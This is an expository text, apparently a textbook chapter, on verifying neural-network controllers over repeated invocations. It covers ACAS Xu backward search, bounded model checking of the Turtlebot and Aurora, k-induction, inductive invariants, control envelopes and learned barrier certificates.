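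## What a single-invocation check says about a system that runs in a loop

A controller's output helps determine its next input, but a query about one invocation doesn't include this effect. UNSAT for the toy query means that the network outputs a turn command for every pair of distances in the box. Whether the robot stays clear of obstacles also depends on how it moves and which distances the network receives next.

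Suppose the toy robot moves 5 cm each time the network outputs forward, and it enters a narrow dead end with 0.15 m free at the side and 0.4 m ahead. The side reading is below 0.2, so the UNSAT result does not cover this passage. The network keeps outputting forward because y stays at or above zero until the front distance f drops below 0.15. The sixth step would reduce f to 0.1 m, but the robot touches the wall at 0.135 m, so it collides during that step.

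Outputs that are sensible one by one can add up to bad behaviour. A robot that keeps turning right and then left never drives into anything, but it never reaches its target either. Good advice to an aircraft can also come too late, as in ACAS Xu's property 3, where the aircraft would meet in less than a second. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) notes that several papers had verified single-run properties of networks for the ACAS X family, but that such networks could still guide aircraft into near collisions.

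### ACAS Xu: searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks together with the motion of the two aircraft. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are exact, and the other aircraft carries out every advisory immediately and perfectly. The networks run once a second. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the networks' range, and ends in failure if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

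Following every possible start forwards through a minute or more of flight would be very expensive, so they started from the failures:

1. They divided the near-collision states into 1,267,200 cells. Each cell spans 500 feet of position in each direction, 100 feet per second of each aircraft's speed and 1.5 degrees of heading, and has one particular last advisory.
2. For each cell, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The result is exact, because the model's equations of motion are linear while the advisory stays the same.
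3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept the ones that produce the advisory in question.
4. They went back another second, and another, until either no earlier states remained or one of them lay beyond 60,760 feet. In the second case they had a complete path from a permitted start to a near collision.

The third step would normally need a verifier, since a cell contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran avoided this with a quantised version of the system, which rounds the state to the centre of its cell before running the network. One run then gives the network's output for every state in the cell, however large the network is. The rounding changes only the network's inputs, not its weights. A path through the quantised system may not exist in the original, so they replayed each path's starting state on the original networks. If the replay was safe, they made the cells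 smaller and searched again.

The search usually found an unsafe case in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the replay too. In one case the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and an intruder crosses its path at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the slow aircraft cannot get clear in time. A longer range might give it enough time.

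A second case, a tail chase, is more worrying because there would have been no near collision without the system. The aircraft flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. Given the starting values in the published trace, they would pass about 4,260 feet apart if both flew straight. The system advises clear of conflict for seven seconds, then orders a weak right turn and keeps the aircraft turning right until it has turned almost 90 degrees. This brings it back into the intruder's path, and 61 seconds after the start the two are 254 feet apart.

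Proofs of the single-run properties could not have ruled this out, because the aircraft is too slow for properties 1, 3 and 4 to apply and the intruder's heading is outside the narrow range in property 6.

Another trace shows a fault caused by how the input represents an angle. With an intruder flying at 390 feet per second, the system orders a weak left turn for 86 seconds, then switches to a strong right turn as the intruder's direction θ passes from just above −π to just below π. That is a change of little more than a degree, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this the likely cause of the near collision that follows. A local robustness query would have missed the jump, because a small box around −π does not contain π.

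They also ran simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number of encounters in the earlier certification work, with starting points drawn evenly from the whole operating range. They found an average of 17 unsafe cases per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when the aircraft were still closing vertically, so most batches of the second kind had none.

The simulations were therefore enough to show that the system could fail, but they did not show well where it could fail. In 150 million simulated level encounters, no unsafe case had the aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882. When the vertical gap was closing, the fastest unsafe cases were at 343 feet per second in simulation and 964 in the search. Certification work also tends to compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, and a system can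 do well on that comparison while still causing a few collisions of its own, as in the tail chase.

Most of the unsafe cases involved a slow aircraft, so Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With cells half as wide in position and speed, the search checked all 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes and found none unsafe. This proves the quantised system safe at those speeds, but not the original one. An operator could deploy the quantised version, which would behave like a large lookup table.

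The model checks for near collisions only at whole seconds. Two aircraft that approach head-on at 2,200 feet per second cross a 1,000-foot circle in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The favourable assumptions also weaken the proof, since a real intruder may turn, but they make the counterexamples more convincing, because the system fails even with perfect sensors and perfect obedience.

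### Queries over several invocations

An ordinary verifier can also handle a sequence of runs if the engineer builds the sequence into the query. Kazak and colleagues did this in a tool called Verily, and Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, developed the approach further in whiRL. The engineer supplies three conditions: I(x) for the inputs at which a run may start, B(x) for bad states, and a transition relation T(x, x′), which holds if x′ can be the next input after x. For k invocations, the query is whether there are inputs x1, …, xk such that

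I(x1) and T(x1, x2) and … and T(x_{k−1}, x_k) and (B(x1) or … or B(x_k)).

Bounded model checking covers k invocations of the network in one query. The next input depends on the network's output, so the query needs a copy of the network for each invocation. whiRL places the k copies side by side in one large network and adds the transition relation to the input condition P, which then constrains outputs as well as inputs.

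For the toy robot in a dead end, I could be f ≥ 0.4 and s = 0.15, and B could be f < 0.135. While the robot drives forward, T is f′ = f − 0.05 and s′ = s. The answer is UNSAT for every k up to 6 and SAT for k = 7, because the robot needs six steps to hit the wall. The UNSAT answer for k = 6 is correct, but an engineer who stopped there would miss the collision. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and raising it as time permits.

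The transition relation is often too complicated to write exactly. As with input bounds, including impossible steps can only cause false alarms, but if a possible step is left out, the proof doesn't cover that step.

In the worst case, a verifier must check 2^n cases for a network with n ReLUs and 2^(kn) cases for k copies of it. For the toy network, that is 4 cases for one invocation and 16,384 for seven. The input bounds also get looser with each successive copy.

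### The Turtlebot turning on the spot

Amir and colleagues used such queries to find policies that would keep the Turtlebot turning forever. Without a map, it is hard to say how the readings change when the robot drives forward, since new obstacles can come into view in any direction. Turning on the spot is easier. The robot turns by 30°, the angle between neighbouring beams, so after a right turn each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. If the seven readings from left to right were

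l1, l2, l3, l4, l5, l6, l7,

they become

l2, l3, l4, l5, l6, l7, l8,

and only l8 is new. The distance to the target stays the same, and its angle changes by a twelfth of a full circle. Amir and colleagues call this a sliding window, and they chose the beam spacing to make it possible.

One query checks for a right turn followed by a left turn. After these two invocations, the robot faces its original direction and gets its original readings. The policy is deterministic, so it makes the same two choices again, and a query with k = 2 establishes an endless loop. Two other queries check for twelve consecutive left turns or twelve consecutive right turns, which turn the robot full circle.

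The sliding window also keeps the number of free inputs small. Twelve invocations have 108 inputs in total, but the robot sees only twelve different directions. Adding the target's distance and starting angle gives 14 independent numbers. The table combines the results for all 780 policies.

| Query | k | ReLUs | Independent inputs | Usual time | SAT | UNSAT | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
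| Collision (three queries) | 1 | 32 | 9 | seconds | 2,126 | 214 | 0 |
| Right, then left | 2 | 64 | 10 | minutes | 619 | 160 | 1 |
| Full circle (two queries) | 12 | 384 | 14 | hours | 293 | 816 | 451 |

About 29% of the full-circle queries reached the 12-hour time limit. Although the network is tiny, twelve copies of it have more ReLUs than an ACAS Xu network.

The loop queries changed the ranking of the training algorithms. PPO had produced the most policies without collisions, but 214 of its 260 policies could get stuck turning right and left, compared with 145 of Reinforce's. Of the 28 policies that passed all three collision queries, only two, both from PPO, also passed the loop queries.

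A policy that passes these queries could still fail to make progress, for example by turning right twice and then left twice, or by driving round in a square, because no query covered those patterns. As in the collision queries, the chosen action also had to win by a margin, here divided by k, so UNSAT does not rule out loops that contain a closer decision. The two-step query may also miss loops in which the target angle wraps round from 1 to 0. The study's appendix scales the angle to run from 0 to 1 and lets it change by 1/12, but has no case for the wrap, so the query misses these loops unless the code handles them separately.

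A SAT answer is based on exact readings and surroundings that stay still. In one of the study's simulations, adding an obstacle 30° to the left changed the inputs enough for the robot to leave its loop and reach the target. Sensor noise might sometimes have the same effect, but the researchers confirmed looping behaviour on the physical robot, so noise does not reliably end it.

### A controller for internet traffic

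Aurora is a neural network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input is the last ten observations, each with three measurements: whether delays are rising, how long they are compared with the shortest delay so far, and how much data the computer sends for each unit that arrives. The output raises, lowers or keeps the sending rate. Each new observation pushes out the oldest, so successive inputs again form a sliding window. Eliyahu and colleagues replaced Aurora's smooth activation functions with ReLUs and retrained the network before verifying it.

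On a connection with short delays and heavy losses, where the computer sends at least twice as much data as arrives, Aurora should lower its rate. A query about a single decision (k = 1) returned SAT, with an input for which Aurora kept its rate unchanged. One such decision does little harm if the next one corrects it, so the researchers also checked whether Aurora could go on forever without lowering its rate.

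Researchers searched for cycles, which are sequences of inputs that return to an earlier input without a reduction on the way. They found none of length 8 or less. The queries took seconds for lengths up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, and hours for 7 and 8. The queries for lengths 9 and 10 reached the 24-hour limit, so a cycle longer than 8 remained possible.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) settled the matter in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* by dropping the requirement that the sequence form a cycle. They searched for any five successive inputs, starting anywhere, at which losses stay heavy and Aurora never lowers its rate. After about four and a half hours, the verifier returned UNSAT, meaning that no such inputs exist. An endless failure would have to contain five of them in a row, so no endless failure can occur. The result also implies that Aurora lowers its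 rate at least once in any five successive decisions while these conditions last.

This is a form of k-induction. It covers runs of any length because the sequence of five inputs may start at any state, not only a permitted starting state. But the sequence may also start at a state the system could never reach, in which case a SAT result is inconclusive and the engineer has to try a larger k.

### When one invocation is enough

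A query about a single run can sometimes establish a property of a system that runs indefinitely. Kazak and colleagues checked whether Custard, another traffic controller, could get stuck at a rate far below what the connection allows. They looked for a history in which all the observations are the same, no data is lost, and the network leaves the rate unchanged. Every later history would then be identical, so the rate would never change. Marabou returned UNSAT in about a minute, meaning that no such history exists. This rules out getting stuck at a constant low rate, but not cycling between two low rates.

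An inductive invariant gives a more general argument. Let S be a set of states of the whole system, including the robot and its surroundings. The argument has four premises:

1. Every starting state is in S.
2. In every state in S, the network chooses an action from a permitted list for that state.
3. Every permitted action leads from a state in S to another state in S.
4. No state in S is a collision.

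The system starts in S, and each step keeps it there, so it never reaches a collision however long it runs. Only the second premise involves the network, and it concerns one invocation at a time. A verifier can check this premise by using P to describe the readings that states in S can produce and Q to describe a choice that is not permitted. The third premise is about motion.

A robot moves along a line with a fixed obstacle ahead. Its lidar is a distance d from the obstacle, and the set S contains every state with d ≥ 0.135 m. A forward step shortens d by 0.05 m, and any other action leaves d unchanged. To keep the robot in S, the network may output a forward step only if d ≥ 0.185 m.

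Suppose the robot starts in S. If d is at least 0.185, a forward step leaves at least 0.185 − 0.05 = 0.135 m. If d is between 0.135 and 0.185, the robot does not move forward and d stays the same. The robot is still in S in both cases, so the same reasoning applies to the next step. Therefore d never falls below 0.135 m, however many steps the robot takes.

An UNSAT answer to the Turtlebot's forward-collision query is weaker than the premise the argument needs about the network, because the query leaves out most nearby flat walls and cases where the network chooses forward by less than the margin. To support the argument, P would have to allow every reading that can occur with an obstacle less than 0.185 m ahead, and the margin would have to be zero. The toy network would fail this stricter test because of the narrow dead end. In a straight corridor with a constant side distance between 0.2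 and 1 m, its original UNSAT answer is enough for the argument.

Outside this simple setting, other premises can fail.

If the obstacle moves towards the robot, d shrinks even when the robot only turns. The premise about motion then fails for all three actions. Retraining the network cannot fix this; the robot would need to be able to reverse. Otherwise the engineer can claim only that the robot does not drive into obstacles, not that obstacles never hit it.

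Turning causes a different problem because, in a room, it points the front beam at something else, so d can jump from 0.8 m to 0.1 m in one step. S therefore has to describe obstacles in every direction, for example by requiring that none is within 0.135 m of the lidar. For a round robot, a turn preserves this condition. But a forward step must now keep the robot clear of obstacles that no beam detects, such as the table leg between two beams, and no rule based on the seven readings can ensure that without also stopping the robot on an open floor.

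Sensor error is easier to deal with. If the lidar can read up to 1 cm too long, the argument still holds as long as the network never goes forward for a reading below 0.195 m. If a step can also be up to 2 mm too long, the limit becomes 0.197 m.

Once Bak and Tran's backward search has found every state from which a collision can follow, the remaining states form an inductive invariant of the quantised system. The search computes this set, so an engineer does not have to think of an invariant such as d ≥ 0.135.

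### Deriving the query from a control envelope

If a vehicle cannot stop instantly, S has to account for its speed. Suppose a car is following another that travels at constant speed, with a gap of p, a closing speed of v and a maximum braking deceleration of B. Under maximum braking, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before the car stops closing in, so S can contain the states with p > v²/(2B). At a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking of 5 m/s², the gap must exceed 10 metres.

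Full braking is always permitted. Accelerating at a rate a until the next decision, T seconds later, is permitted only if the car could still brake in time afterwards:

p − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

For a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.5 seconds, the gap must be more than 17.35 metres. A control envelope is a rule that specifies which actions are permitted in each state. The network can select any permitted action, for example to save fuel or give a smoother ride.

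Teuber and colleagues turn such an envelope into a verification query. First, someone proves in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, that any controller within the envelope is safe for unlimited time. A program called ModelPlex then converts the envelope into a formula relating the state to the chosen action. The query is whether any state in the invariant makes the network choose an action that violates the formula. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the answer is UNSAT, meaning no such state exists, the safety guarantee also applies to the network.

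This also justifies the input bounds. Unlike the distance threshold in ACAS Xu's property 1, a limit such as 17.35 metres follows from the braking distance. The engineer therefore knows why the bound matters even if a proof of the network fails.

But these conditions contain squares and products, which most network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues' second method, Mosaic, encloses each curve in straight pieces, divides the problem into linear queries and passes them to the verifier nnenum. It then checks every region of counterexamples against the original formula to discard counterexamples that exist only because of the approximation. For their aircraft example, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding every "or" directly could have produced 39 trillion.

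That example is a vertical collision-avoidance system, which tells aircraft to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu tells them to turn. It has a separate network for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs in each. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them for encounters in which the intruder flies level:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Regions of counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb; do not descend | both safe | about 20 minutes each | none |
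| The other six | all unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one of the unsafe cases, the system first commands a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute. The network then commands an equally fast descent, and a near collision follows six seconds later. In general, though, a SAT answer to such a query shows only that the network has left the envelope, and an action outside a cautious envelope may still be safe.

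The two safe results have limits. The analysis ignored "clear of conflict" outputs, so it does not cover times when the system gives no instruction. The researchers also found counterexamples for these two networks when the intruder climbs or descends. Because the system changes networks whenever its advice changes, an inductive argument for the whole loop must hold for every network it can switch to. Six of the eight networks are unsafe, so the complete system has no such proof.

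The method was faster on car-following networks, where it proved safety or listed all counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship in changing winds. It performed very well on average, but verification showed that unlikely gusts made it unsafe in large parts of the input space.

### Certificates learned by a second network

The envelope method requires a suitable invariant that is already known. For a new robot, one may not be known yet, so many researchers train a second network to find it. The network represents a barrier certificate, a function b of the state that is at least zero in every starting state and negative in every collision state. If no step can take b from zero or above to below zero, the states with b ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant. For the robot on a line, b = d − 0.135 would work.

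Training produces only a candidate certificate b, which a verifier still has to check. The verifier searches for a state where b ≥ 0 but b is negative one step later. This query involves one run of the controller and two of the certificate, however long the system will operate. It also needs a model of how the robot moves between the two states. If the robot moves 5 cm per step in the model but its wheels sometimes carry it 6 cm, the certificate may not hold for the real robot even though it is valid for the model.

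*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports that most methods for checking learned certificates for controllers assume full knowledge of the system and rely heavily on general logic solvers, which scale poorly to deep networks. Teuber and colleagues found in 2024 that comparable proofs for unlimited time had covered networks of at most 30 neurons. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead uses linear bound propagation, the technique behind α,β-CROWN. Control barrier functions are a variant for systems whose controller can still choose its action, and they require that at least one choice keep b from becoming negative.

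Both approaches join a verifier's answer about the network to a mathematical argument about motion. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes linking the two as a central challenge. The theorem prover checks every step of its own argument, but it cannot check an UNSAT answer that comes without a proof, and a false one would undermine the conclusion about the whole system. Proofs like those from Marabou could supply the missing evidence, provided the theorem prover can read them and they cover the same formula.
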